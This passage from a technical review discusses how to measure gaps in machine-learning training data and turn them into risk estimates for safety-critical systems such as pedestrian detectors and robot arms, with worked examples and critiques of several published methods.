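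Random forests fail differently because each tree returns the value of its outermost region for any point beyond the range of the data, so the trees' predictions vary no more far from the data than at its edge. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) shows an example in which the forest's prediction interval keeps the same width outside the data while the predictions become unreliable. A linear regression's interval does widen with distance, but it is valid only if the true relationship is a straight line.

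### A bound on the error

If both the true function and the model change at limited rates, an input close to an example with a small error must also have a fairly small error. Let f be the true function, h the model, x the input and x_i the nearest example, at distance d. Going from h(x) to f(x) by way of the example gives three differences:

|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ |h(x) − h(x_i)| + |h(x_i) − f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) − f(x)|

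The middle term is the error at the example, e_i. If the model changes by at most K_h per unit of distance and the true function by at most K_f, then:

|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ e_i + (K_h + K_f) · d

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes a network to which the bound could apply. It estimates how far an aircraft's nose wheel is from the centreline of a taxiway, using images from a camera on the wing. Suppose, as a simplification, that only the centreline's horizontal position in the image matters, and that for each pixel it moves, the true distance changes by at most 0.01 metres and the network's estimate by at most 0.03. If the error at the nearest example is 0.1 metres, the error at an input 20 pixels away is at most 0.1 + (0.01 + 0.03) × 20 = 0.9 metres. At 50 pixels, the limit is 2.1 metres. To guarantee an error below 1 metre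 everywhere, the developers would need an example within 22.5 pixels of every possible position, which is a requirement on the covering radius.

The bound limits how large the error can be but does not predict it. At 50 pixels the network could still be exactly right.

Developers rarely know either rate. Calculating a large network's exact rate is computationally hard. They can calculate an upper bound instead, by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs, but this bound is usually too far above the real rate to be useful. For example, the taxiing network has about 100 layers, and if each could enlarge a difference by 10 percent, the bound would be about 13,800.

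The rate of the true function is even harder to find, because nobody has a formula for that function. The steepest change between any two examples gives only a lower limit on the rate. Two examples 40 pixels apart may have the same correct output while the function rises and falls steeply between them, and gaps like this are where developers need to know the rate.

For classification, the bound fails at the boundary between classes, where the correct answer jumps. If "pedestrian" counts as 1 and "no pedestrian" as 0, two frames a distance δ apart on either side of the boundary imply a rate of change of at least 1/δ, which grows without limit as the frames get closer. Developers can sometimes show that a network gives the same answer everywhere within a small radius of an example, but this doesn't show that the correct answer stays the same there. In a learned representation, frames with different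 correct labels, such as the person carrying a mattress and the parked van, can even be zero distance apart.

### Set-difference coverage and moving to new places

Without usable rates, engineers have to test whether measures of the data predict errors. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed set-difference combinatorial coverage for this purpose. It compares two data sets with each other, so nobody has to decide which combinations are possible. If T_t is the set of t-way combinations in the training data and U_t the set in data from use, the measure is:

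SDCC = |U_t \ T_t| / |U_t|

The numerator is the number of combinations that occur in use but not in training. If the data from use contain 60 two-way combinations and six of them are absent from training, SDCC is 0.1.

The best-known test used satellite images with and without aircraft. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, report that a classifier trained on images of Southern California lost accuracy in Northern California, while one trained on the north lost none in the south. The northern images covered 10 percent more of the southern set's two-way combinations than vice versa. The southern training set was larger, with 21,151 images against 10,849, and *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* argues that engineers could have predicted this surprising result from SDCC. But the test compares only one pair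 of regions, and a random guess about which classifier would lose more accuracy would be right half the time.

Experiments that change the training data provide better evidence. Lanus and Freeman describe one in which engineers removed one combination at a time from the training set, trained a new model from scratch and compared its performance on test images with and without that combination. They kept the size of the training set and all other settings constant. When the task was to detect aircraft in satellite images, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the camera's maximum angle from vertical affected neither. A gap in camera angles would therefore lower a coverage score without lowering these measures of performance.

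Lanus and Freeman also cite an experiment in which engineers added a small number of images from the new region to the training set. Choosing images that contained combinations missing from the training set gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

### Results for rotated digits

Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region in an autoencoder's representation, which they divided into 25 squares. They called an image covered if each of the six pairs of its factor values occurred together in at least one upright image.

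| Rotation | Accuracy | Combinations in rotated images but not in upright ones | Combinations in upright images but not in rotated ones | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
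| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network was 12 to 31 percentage points more accurate on covered images, whose combinations had all appeared in training, so a missing combination is a useful sign of difficulty. However, few of the errors at small rotations were on uncovered images (about 7 percent at 15 degrees). At 90 degrees, the network was wrong on 79 percent of covered images.

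The third column shows SDCC as a developer would use it to look for gaps. It stays between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy falls from 95 to 17 percent. Only the reverse difference, in the fourth column, rises steadily as accuracy falls, but it does not measure gaps in the training data. If developers trained a detector in all weathers and used it only on clear days, the reverse difference would be large, but they would have no reason to expect more errors.

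The result also depended heavily on the choice of factors. Without the autoencoder region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its brightness or closed loops. Developers looking for gaps in driving data face the same problem if none of their tags describes what has changed.

### Attempts to extend the result

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* compared the reverse difference for correctly classified and misclassified test items, using six public data sets and three types of classifier. The two values differed in every case except a decision tree on yeast protein data, though how much they differed depended strongly on the data set.

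The sizes of the two groups may account for much of this. A test set from the rice grain data has 762 items, and a decision tree with 92 percent accuracy misclassifies about 61 of them. Each item contains 35 four-way combinations, so the 61 misclassified items contain at most 2,135, while the 701 correctly classified items could contain about ten times as many. The misclassified group would therefore lack more of the training combinations even if errors fell at random. The yeast data, the one exception, fits this explanation because the tree was 48 percent accurate on it, which made the two groups almost equal in size.

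The study's main proposal was to count combinations in a learned space that separates the classes. The best of three ways to learn such a space increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it the same in five and reduced it in three. All three methods learned from the whole data set, including the test items' labels, but developers would not have labels for new inputs.

Checking only whether a combination is present may also be too crude for a model that learns from repetition. In a pilot study with several classical algorithms and one public data set, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination appeared and varied the imbalance in those frequencies. Imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. A feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

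### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they measure soil or vegetation at a few hundred places and use a model to map a continent. Meyer and Pebesma developed a way to find where the error measured in testing still applies. They divide each input variable by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance to the model. The dissimilarity index of a new location is then:

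DI = (distance to the nearest training point) / (average distance between training points)

They calibrate the index using cross-validation, in which developers split the training data into parts and test a model on each part after training it on the others. For every training point, they calculate the DI to the nearest point outside its own part. The 95th percentile of these values becomes the threshold, and locations with a DI below it form the area of applicability. Within this area, the average error should be about the same as in cross-validation.

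Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, with 25 to 100 training points each. Because they generated the true values from climate variables, they could calculate the error everywhere. With the 95th percentile as the threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. The error outside the area was considerably higher.

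In one of these tasks, with 50 training points and true values from 0 to 1, the correlation between DI and the absolute error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The root-mean-square error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.38 outside it and 0.08 in cross-validation. Disagreement among the forest's trees followed a different pattern from the true error. These results are among the clearest evidence that distance from the data can predict error, but the root-mean-square error for the whole map was just 0.10, so only a few percent of the map can have been outside the area.

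The simulations suit the method because the true values followed exactly from the climate variables, so most of the error had to come from missing coverage. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship where the inputs predict the outcome poorly. They also chose the threshold that worked best in these same 972 tasks, so the close agreement is not independent evidence that it works. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package for assessing spatial models, the version of the method they published in 2021 instead sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

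DI uses only the nearest training point, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance.

How developers divide the data for cross-validation matters as much as the distance. Meyer and Pebesma placed ten training points around each of 50 locations. Dividing the points at random gave an estimated error of 0.021, because most held-back points had close neighbours in the training data. Holding back whole clusters gave 0.039. Each method also set the area where its estimate should apply. The true error was 0.024 inside the smaller area set by random division and 0.043 inside the larger area set by clusters. Frames from one drive form a cluster, so an error estimate from random division would apply only in conditions very close to those of the recorded drives.

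### Recent tests on robots and images

Evidence from perception and control is more mixed. Braat and colleagues tested a coverage-based score on a trajectory planner and found that it correlated only weakly with the planner's errors. Gu and Easwaran's partitioning tree separated accurate from inaccurate predictions clearly in some settings and hardly at all in others.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested an inexpensive robot arm on picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. Several types of model learned the task from 12 to 200 human demonstrations. Cowling used camera images to locate the ball in each demonstration and trial, then correlated success with the ball's distance from the nearest training position. With 12 demonstrations, the rank correlation was −0.53, so the arm tended to fail more often when the ball was farther from the training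 positions. With 200 demonstrations, it was +0.15. Distance probably mattered less because most trial positions were then close to a training position. Cowling considers the result suggestive but not established, and the trials used only ten ball positions.

The amount of data had a clearer effect. One model, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. Error on held-out demonstrations fell as the training set grew, but among models trained on the same demonstrations, this error did not predict which models would succeed.

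*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on combinations of visual properties left out of their training data. In models trained on the position and size of objects, accuracy on size rose from 46.3 percent when the training data contained a quarter of the combinations to 99.7 percent when it contained three quarters. More images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. In a test with shapes and colours, accuracy on the missing combinations was near 40 percent when each shape appeared with an average of two colours, between 59 and 100 percent with four, and 100 percent with six or more.

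These results suggest that an empty cell is more dangerous when the cells around it are also empty. Developers could rank gaps by how many neighbouring combinations the data contain. But generating simple images differs greatly from detecting pedestrians, so developers cannot assume that six neighbours are enough.

### Errors where there are many examples

A model can also fail where the data are dense. Suppose the annotators of the pedestrian detector's data never label people pushing bicycles as pedestrians. Training on hundreds of frames showing such people would then make the detector ignore them. If the same annotators label the test set, the detector's measured accuracy on these frames could be 100 percent. In the distance bound, e_i is the error relative to the truth, so a small error relative to a wrong label does not make e_i small.

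Ambiguity also sets a minimum error rate. If 70 percent of a group of indistinguishable foggy frames contain a person, a detector that gives them all the same answer will be wrong on at least 30 percent of them.

Misleading correlations can also cause errors. In one demonstration, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the training images lacked combinations such as a husky in snow. Counting the images for each pairing of animal and background would expose this gap, but only if someone had tagged the backgrounds.

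Cowling's robot arm is a recent example. In 96 percent of their trials, Diffusion Policy models trained on the original demonstrations never moved the arm from its resting position. The demonstrations began with idle frames, recorded before the person moved the arm. In a comparison of four pairs of models, removing those frames raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. The idle frames had probably taught the models that an arm at rest stays at rest. This state would have appeared very well covered in a count of examples. Held-back demonstrations did not reveal the problem either, because the person always moved the arm eventually. Cowling compares the failure to that of driving models that do not set off again after stopping, because a stopped car in their training data usually stays stopped.

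### Correct outputs where there are few examples

A gap in training data is harmless if the model's inductive bias leads it to generalise correctly across the gap. *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, by IQT, a US non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, compares aircraft detection at places seen in training with detection at new places. Having seen a place in training improved detection there only slightly for most types of aircraft, but considerably for a few, such as the Xian H-6 bomber. A gap in locations can therefore matter much more for some of a model's classes than for others.

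Easy conditions also need fewer examples than hard ones. Braat and colleagues try to account for this with their score for driving scenes:

competence = coverage · (1 − complexity)

Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and combines the variety of objects in the scene, the number of obstacles, and the type and distance of other road users together with the car's own speed. A simple scene with complexity 0.2 and half the required examples scores 0.4, as does a difficult scene with complexity 0.6 and all the required examples. An empty straight road scores zero if it never appears in the training data, however easy it is. The formula is based on the idea that difficult scenes need more data, yet once a difficult scene has the required number of examples, adding more cannot raise its score.

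### Models trained on data that developers cannot inspect

Developers often take a model that another organisation has pre-trained on a very large collection of data and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own smaller data set. They can count every example in their own set, but often cannot inspect the earlier collection. If the pedestrian detector had been fine-tuned, its 20 frames of foggy nights with heavy occlusion might add to thousands of similar images in the earlier collection, or to none.

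Cowling's results show that models trained on the same demonstrations can perform very differently. After 12 demonstrations, ACT succeeded only once, while π0.5, a model pre-trained on robot data, succeeded in 16 of 40 trials. Any measure of those demonstrations would give both models the same coverage. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the models also differ in size and design. π0.5 also lost its advantage as demonstrations were added. Even with 200, it succeeded in only 73 percent of its trials, a lower rate than ACT's with 100. A third model, SmolVLA, was also pre-trained, but it failed to move the arm at all in 47 percent of its trials.

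Pre-training makes conclusions about both dense and sparse regions less reliable. The model may carry over misleading correlations from the pre-training data, and fine-tuning on a narrow data set can erase abilities the model already had. Public images used to test the model may also have been in the pre-training data, which would make the results look too good. Lanus and Freeman add that a model's suppliers may not tell those who reuse it in a different environment about its known problems.

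A model's earlier training also affects how it handles gaps in new data. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) trained small add-on models, called readouts, to estimate viewing direction from the internal features of vision models with fixed weights. For directions outside the readouts' training data, some errors exceeded 90 degrees, the average error of a random guess, so these estimates were systematically reversed. This happened mainly when a readout used the vision model's input instead of its deeper features. The views from these directions also had unfamiliar camera elevations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of direction from that of elevation.

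Some methods no longer work as intended when a model is fine-tuned. Developers can test the effect of a gap by leaving foggy frames out of the fine-tuning data, but they cannot remove what the model learned about fog before fine-tuning. The distance bound still holds, because the points where the model's true error is known can be test examples, though it still requires the rates.

Developers can also examine the model instead of its data. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model is more likely to fail on a combination of concepts if the individual concepts are hard to recover from its internal representation. Developers can calculate this difficulty from examples of the single concepts, then use it to choose which combinations to test first. For the pedestrian detector, they could estimate how strongly fog, darkness and occlusion interfere with one another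 in its representation before collecting any frames that show all three.

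## Turning a gap in the data into a tested hazard and a risk estimate

To rank gaps in the training data by risk, engineers need each condition's exposure (how often it occurs in use), the system's failure rate in that condition and the severity of a failure there. A list of gaps is not enough, because a condition with few training examples may almost never occur in use, or the system may handle it correctly.

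### Weighting failures by exposure and severity

Suppose the developers have retrained the pedestrian detector and measured how often it now misses a pedestrian in each of two conditions. A condition's exposure is the share of all encounters with pedestrians that occur in it.

| Condition | Exposure | Failure rate | Exposure × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
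| Foggy night with heavy occlusion | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

The foggy condition is 300 times rarer than a clear day but contributes more than three times as much to the total probability of failure. Halving the detector's failure rate in the foggy condition would therefore prevent more failures than making it perfect on clear days.

Including severity gives the risk:

R = Σ p(c) · f(c) · s(c)

Here p(c) is the exposure of condition c, f(c) is the failure rate and s(c) is the average harm per failure. If cars drive more slowly in fog and a miss there does half as much harm, fog still contributes about 1.7 times as much risk as clear days.

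An error in the exposure estimate can change the ranking. If foggy nights with heavy occlusion made up 0.05 percent of encounters instead of 0.2 percent, they would contribute slightly less to the failure probability than clear days do.

Developers can use exposure to rank gaps before testing, because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. A condition that makes up one in 100,000 encounters contributes at most 0.00001, even if the detector always fails in it. But a hundred such conditions could together contribute 0.001, more than both rows of the table combined.

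Foggy frames are hard to collect, but developers need relatively few of them to measure the failure rate in fog. With 300 frames they would see about 30 failures, which puts the true rate between about 7 and 14 percent. On clear days, 10,000 frames would contain one failure on average.

To judge how severe a wrong output is, engineers have to trace its effects on the rest of the system. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. If the vehicle's network misclassifies a pipeline, the path planner receives wrong data, and the vehicle may steer erratically and come too close to the pipeline. The paper combines such chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that lead to an accident, alone or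 together. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the probability of an accident, or work backwards from an acceptable probability to the highest acceptable failure rate for the network.

### Choosing test frames by risk

Developers often have more recordings than they can examine in detail. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, proposes Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), a protocol for choosing which recordings to examine first. It divides the data into slices, which are named subsets that share a condition, such as all frames recorded at night.

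Hüger first asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to list hazards for a pedestrian detector in German cities. Hüger then reviewed the list and kept six slices that simple signals could identify, dropping pedestrian crossings because no available signal was reliable enough. Each slice i receives a weight:

w_i ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Detectability is how easily the detector should cope with the condition, so dividing by it replaces a measured failure rate. Overreliance is the danger that people trust the detector too much because its average performance is good. The weights are engineering judgements. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, plus an optional term for signs of uncertainty. Engineers examine the highest-scoring frames and report which slices still have too little evidence.

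Hüger tried this on 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, and selected the 200 with the highest scores.

| Slice | Signal | Weight | Share of all 1,000 frames | Share of 200 random frames | Share of 200 selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near or behind a vehicle | Detected person close to or overlapping a detected vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
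| Night or low light | Brightness | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | Size of detected person | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | Bright pixels and contrast | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | Number of detected people | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Blur | Sharpness | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The tests used the smallest version of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. A frame counted as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one annotated pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 98.5 percent of the selected frames, 34.0 percent of the random ones, and 35.0 percent of a third set, chosen by a simple rule meant to imitate an engineer's choices. The third set contained about the same shares of hidden and small pedestrians as the whole pool, so it was a weak comparison.

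Most of the increase from 34.0 to 98.5 percent comes from how the protocol counts critical failures. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice, so they could not count however many pedestrians the detector missed. A random set of 200 should contain about 73 frames that belong to a slice, and 68 frames in the random set counted as critical failures, so roughly nine in ten of those that could count did. The increase therefore does not show that the detector is weaker in the selected conditions. It missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected frames (87.3 percent) than in the random ones (95.5 percent).

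The detector's miss rate was also so high, at 87.3 percent, that almost any frame with several pedestrians contained a miss. If misses are independent, a frame with only two pedestrians has a 98 percent chance of at least one miss. The 166 selected frames in the small-pedestrian slice had an average of 13 annotated pedestrians. The 98.5 percent figure therefore mostly shows that the selected frames contain pedestrians. Hüger notes that the selected frames contain more pedestrians than the random frames and warns against treating the results as unbiased estimates of the detector's robustness.

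A more serious problem is that three of the tags come from the output of the detector under test. If the detector misses everyone in a frame, that frame cannot be tagged for a hidden pedestrian, a small pedestrian or a crowd, and it scores zero unless the image is also dark, blurred or affected by glare. The selection therefore tends to leave out frames in which the detector fails completely. Developers could avoid this by taking these three tags from human annotations or a different detector.

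The protocol is also limited to frames already in the pool. Only two frames, or 0.2 percent of the pool, showed night scenes. Both were among the 200 selected, but two frames are far too few to measure a failure rate. The protocol selected none of the three glare frames, because a frame with glare alone scores 0.11 and 249 frames scored at least 0.15 for small pedestrians. Hüger suggests adding quotas for each slice.

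Hüger gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were less common in the 1,000 frames. Developers who want to find gaps should instead estimate exposure from expected use. Otherwise, conditions with fewer examples in the data set receive lower priority.

### Looking for test data that expose defects

Testers of conventional software often list classes of defect, such as division by zero, and write tests likely to reveal them. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, adapt this approach to learned components. Their process, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, has four steps:

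1. Choose a measure of the test data, or a method of altering them, and identify the class of defect it could reveal. For example, t-way coverage can reveal missing conditions, and added noise can reveal sensitivity to small disturbances.
2. Apply it, and add test data if the result falls short of the target.
3. Measure the component's performance on the new data. A drop means that the new data have exposed a weakness.
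4. Repeat with another measure or method to look for other classes of defect.

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a stop-sign recogniser and on a network that marks which pixels of an image show railway track. They altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones.

| Component and measure | Change to the test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, share missed | Artificial snow | 3.33% | 32.6% |
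| Stop signs, share missed | Alterations that produce missing patterns of activity in the network | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Railway track, overlap score | Artificial fog | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway track, overlap score | Random noise | 57.89% | about 5% |

The overlap score measures how closely the area the network marks for each class of object matches the true area, averaged over the classes.

The railway data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent, but this count could not show that fog was missing because the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. The fog test used the same 1,000 images with and without artificial fog, so the lower score must come from the fog and not from a different mix of scenes.

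These results measure how much performance drops under each condition, but they do not rank the conditions by danger. Noise lowered the railway score most, but Sahu and Carlan do not estimate how often a train's camera would produce noise this strong. The stop-sign images behind the 98.33 percent figure may not resemble anything a camera would record. Sahu and Carlan advise developers to check whether artificially created inputs can occur within the ODD.

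Sahu and Carlan also suggest using the third step as a filter that keeps only data on which the system performs poorly. This makes a test set more demanding, but it inflates the measured failure rate. If developers collect 300 foggy frames and keep only the 30 on which the detector fails, its measured failure rate in fog rises from 10 to 100 percent. To estimate risk, they need the results for all 300 frames.

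### Estimating a failure rate for every cell

Dong and colleagues apply the sum of exposure and failure rate to very small cells. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier gives a wrong answer to the next input in use:

λ = Σ p_i · λ_i

Here p_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The estimate takes four steps:

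1. **Divide the input space.** The cells have to be so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. Engineers choose a width just below the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
2. **Estimate each cell's probability in use.** A kernel density estimate, fitted to the collected data, gives the density at the centre of the cell. Multiplying it by the cell's volume gives p_i.
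3. **Estimate each cell's failure rate.** Engineers generate random inputs inside the cell and count how often the classifier's output differs from the cell's correct label.
4. **Add up the products.** The uncertainties of the separate estimates also give an upper confidence limit for λ.

The third step requires a correct label for every cell, including those without data. If all the examples in a cell have the same label, the cell takes that label. If their labels differ, the model sets the cell's failure rate to 1. An empty cell takes its label from a majority vote of the classifier's own outputs.

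Dong and colleagues tested the model on three artificial data sets with two-dimensional inputs. In the first, the smallest distance between examples with different labels was 0.004013, so they divided a 1 × 1 square into 250 × 250 cells.

| Data set | Error on test data | Average failure rate over all cells | Estimated λ | Upper limit (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
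| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the main example, λ is higher than the plain average because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

For all three data sets, however, λ is lower than the test error rate. If the test data follow the distribution in use, the test error rate directly estimates the same probability, so the two figures should roughly agree. The test error rate is nearly ten times λ for the sparse data but only 1.5 times λ for the dense data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell failure rates to the classifiers' robustness to small changes in the input.

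The majority vote may be another reason. Suppose no training frame shows a person carrying a mattress, and the detector outputs "no pedestrian" for every input in a cell of such images. The vote then makes "no pedestrian" the correct label, so the cell's estimated failure rate is zero. Sparse data leave more cells empty, so the model may underestimate failures most where the gaps are largest.

The upper limits also look too low. In the main example, the published variance of λ is 0.000004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002. The formula for the limit, E[λ] + 1.96 · √V[λ], then gives 0.88 percent, not the published 0.49 percent. The published limits fit the formula only if the figures listed as variances are standard deviations. Even a limit of 0.88 percent is below the test error of 1.80 percent.

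The model depends on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues state and discuss openly.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates inputs with different correct labels, and the data reveal it | New examples may lie closer together than any collected so far |
| The data follow the distribution in use | Developers often balance training data across classes |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | The estimated minimum distance may be too large |
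| The classifier is better than random guessing in every cell | It may be wrong throughout an unfamiliar region |
| Inputs are evenly spread within each cell | Natural changes, such as lighting, may favour some inputs over others |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | A classifier that fails in one foggy cell probably also fails in the next |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The estimates of exposure and failure rate may also be poor |

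Images have far too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers (8 or 16 in their experiments on public image collections), estimate the density of the compressed data, and test small regions around a random sample of the collected images. This version does not test conditions missing from the data.

It also appears to count exposure twice. If the data follow the distribution in use, a random sample already contains common conditions more often, and the calculation then also weights each sampled region by its density. Suppose 90 percent of the data are spread evenly over one region and 10 percent over another of the same size. The second region should have a weight of 10 percent but receives only about 1 percent, so rare conditions barely affect the result.

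The model may still be useful for systems with only a few numerical inputs and enough data that most cells contain examples. Developers can compare its estimate with the error on fresh test data. A large difference would suggest that one of the model's assumptions does not hold.

### Closing a confirmed gap

Once tests confirm that a gap causes failures, developers can collect more data, simulate the missing condition, change the system's design or narrow the ODD. After any retraining they should recalculate the whole sum, because an improvement in one condition can make others worse. In the invented example, suppose new data halve the failure rate in the foggy condition but raise the rate on clear days from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The combined failure probability increases from 0.00026 to 0.00028. Dong and colleagues saw a related trade-off in a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs.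 Training its network on deliberately disturbed images, which can improve robustness, lowered average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81.

**Collecting data** is the most direct remedy when the detector fails because it had too few examples. It also provides real frames for testing, which developers have to keep separate from the training frames. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, show how to plan recordings from public maps. They searched OpenStreetMap for places within 10 kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt, Germany, that are difficult for lorries, and found 33 roundabouts open to lorries and 49 tram crossings. The recordings in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, include only four roundabouts, and those in TruckScenes, recorded from a lorry, include ten.

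Developers cannot plan for every condition in this way. Kroth and colleagues rate road layout as very easy to plan for and weather as moderately easy, but roadworks and the behaviour of other road users as hard. For the pedestrian detector, a team could choose a street with many parked cars and wait for a foggy night, but it could not predict when someone would step out from behind a van. It would have to stage that event, preferably with a dummy.

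**Simulation** can produce dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Developers can change one parameter at a time, and they know the correct labels in advance. However, simulated fog, like artificial snow, may differ from the real thing. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic test data can replace collected data. Dong and colleagues consider simulation acceptable if developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check the results with some real-world tests. Even a small check can reveal a large discrepancy. If the detector fails on 10 of 100 real foggy frames, its true failure rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent, so a simulated rate of 1 percent would clearly be too low.

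**Changing the design** is the better choice when the image does not contain enough information. Developers could add a second sensor, reduce the car's speed in fog or make it keep a greater distance. For the underwater vehicle, the hazard analysis lists acoustic guidance and staying as far away as possible when the classification is uncertain. Suppose radar misses 20 percent of pedestrians on foggy nights with heavy occlusion, and its misses are independent of the camera's. Only 2 percent of these pedestrians would then be missed by both sensors, and the condition would add less to the total probability of failure than clear days do. But a van may hide a person from both sensors, so developers have to measure how often the sensors fail together.

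**Narrowing the ODD** avoids the need to make the detector work in the fog, but it makes the system less useful. Developers can exclude only conditions that the car can recognise before it is in danger. Sensors can measure fog and darkness, but they cannot detect a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van, so the developers would have to exclude all foggy nights. If foggy nights make up 1 percent of encounters and the gap makes up 0.2 percent, the restriction excludes five times as many encounters as the gap contains. Because fog can also form during a journey, the car would need a reliable way to detect it and a safe place to stop.

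## Rare and unseen conditions

Developers can test a gap, estimate its risk or exclude it from the ODD only if they know it exists. How easily they can find it depends on whether the data contain a few examples of the condition, contain none, or nobody has listed the parameter that distinguishes the condition.

| Case | Example for the pedestrian detector | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed condition with few examples | Foggy night with heavy occlusion on a city street: 20 frames | Counting frames per cell against a required minimum; density estimates |
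| Listed condition with no examples | The same on a motorway: no frames | Cell coverage, four-way coverage, maximal uncovered patterns |
| Condition that depends on an unlisted parameter | A person carrying a mattress | Sometimes distance in a feature space; otherwise failures in tests or in use |

### Why counts miss unlisted parameters

All the counts in the first two rows use only the tags. Two collections of 10,000 frames can have identical tags even if pedestrians wear clothes of every colour in the first and nobody wears yellow in the second. Cell coverage, t-way coverage, KL divergence, Cramér's V and any other formula that uses only the tags would give the same result for both. Counting larger combinations of tags doesn't help, because clothing colour isn't tagged.

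In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. Tagging the data by weather would have revealed that rain was missing, but not that clothing was the problem. Adding artificial rain to fair-weather frames would have increased the count of rainy frames without adding people in yellow raincoats.

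Distances in a feature space do not depend on the list, so they may reveal such a gap unless the network has discarded the evidence, as in the example of the mattress and the parked van.

Developers can estimate how incomplete a list of parameters is by comparing it with another. Suppose one team names 40 relevant parameters, a second team names 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's parameters. If it also found 60 percent of all relevant parameters, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the teams overlook parameters independently. Two teams that learned from the same handbook will probably overlook the same ones, in which case more than four are missing. Hessami and Sutherland (2020), in *Safety Critical Integrity Assurance in Large Datasets*, consider a related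 check, in which engineers compare data sets from different sources to estimate the probability of encountering missing features.

In a conventional car, the driver handles situations the developers did not foresee. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls these situations unknown scenarios and notes that they are much more likely in complex environments such as urban traffic. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the terminology of industry safety standards still emphasises specifically identified hazards and retains assumptions from human-supervised vehicles.

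### The rule of three

For a listed condition, developers can collect test frames, but even a perfect result leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

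p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

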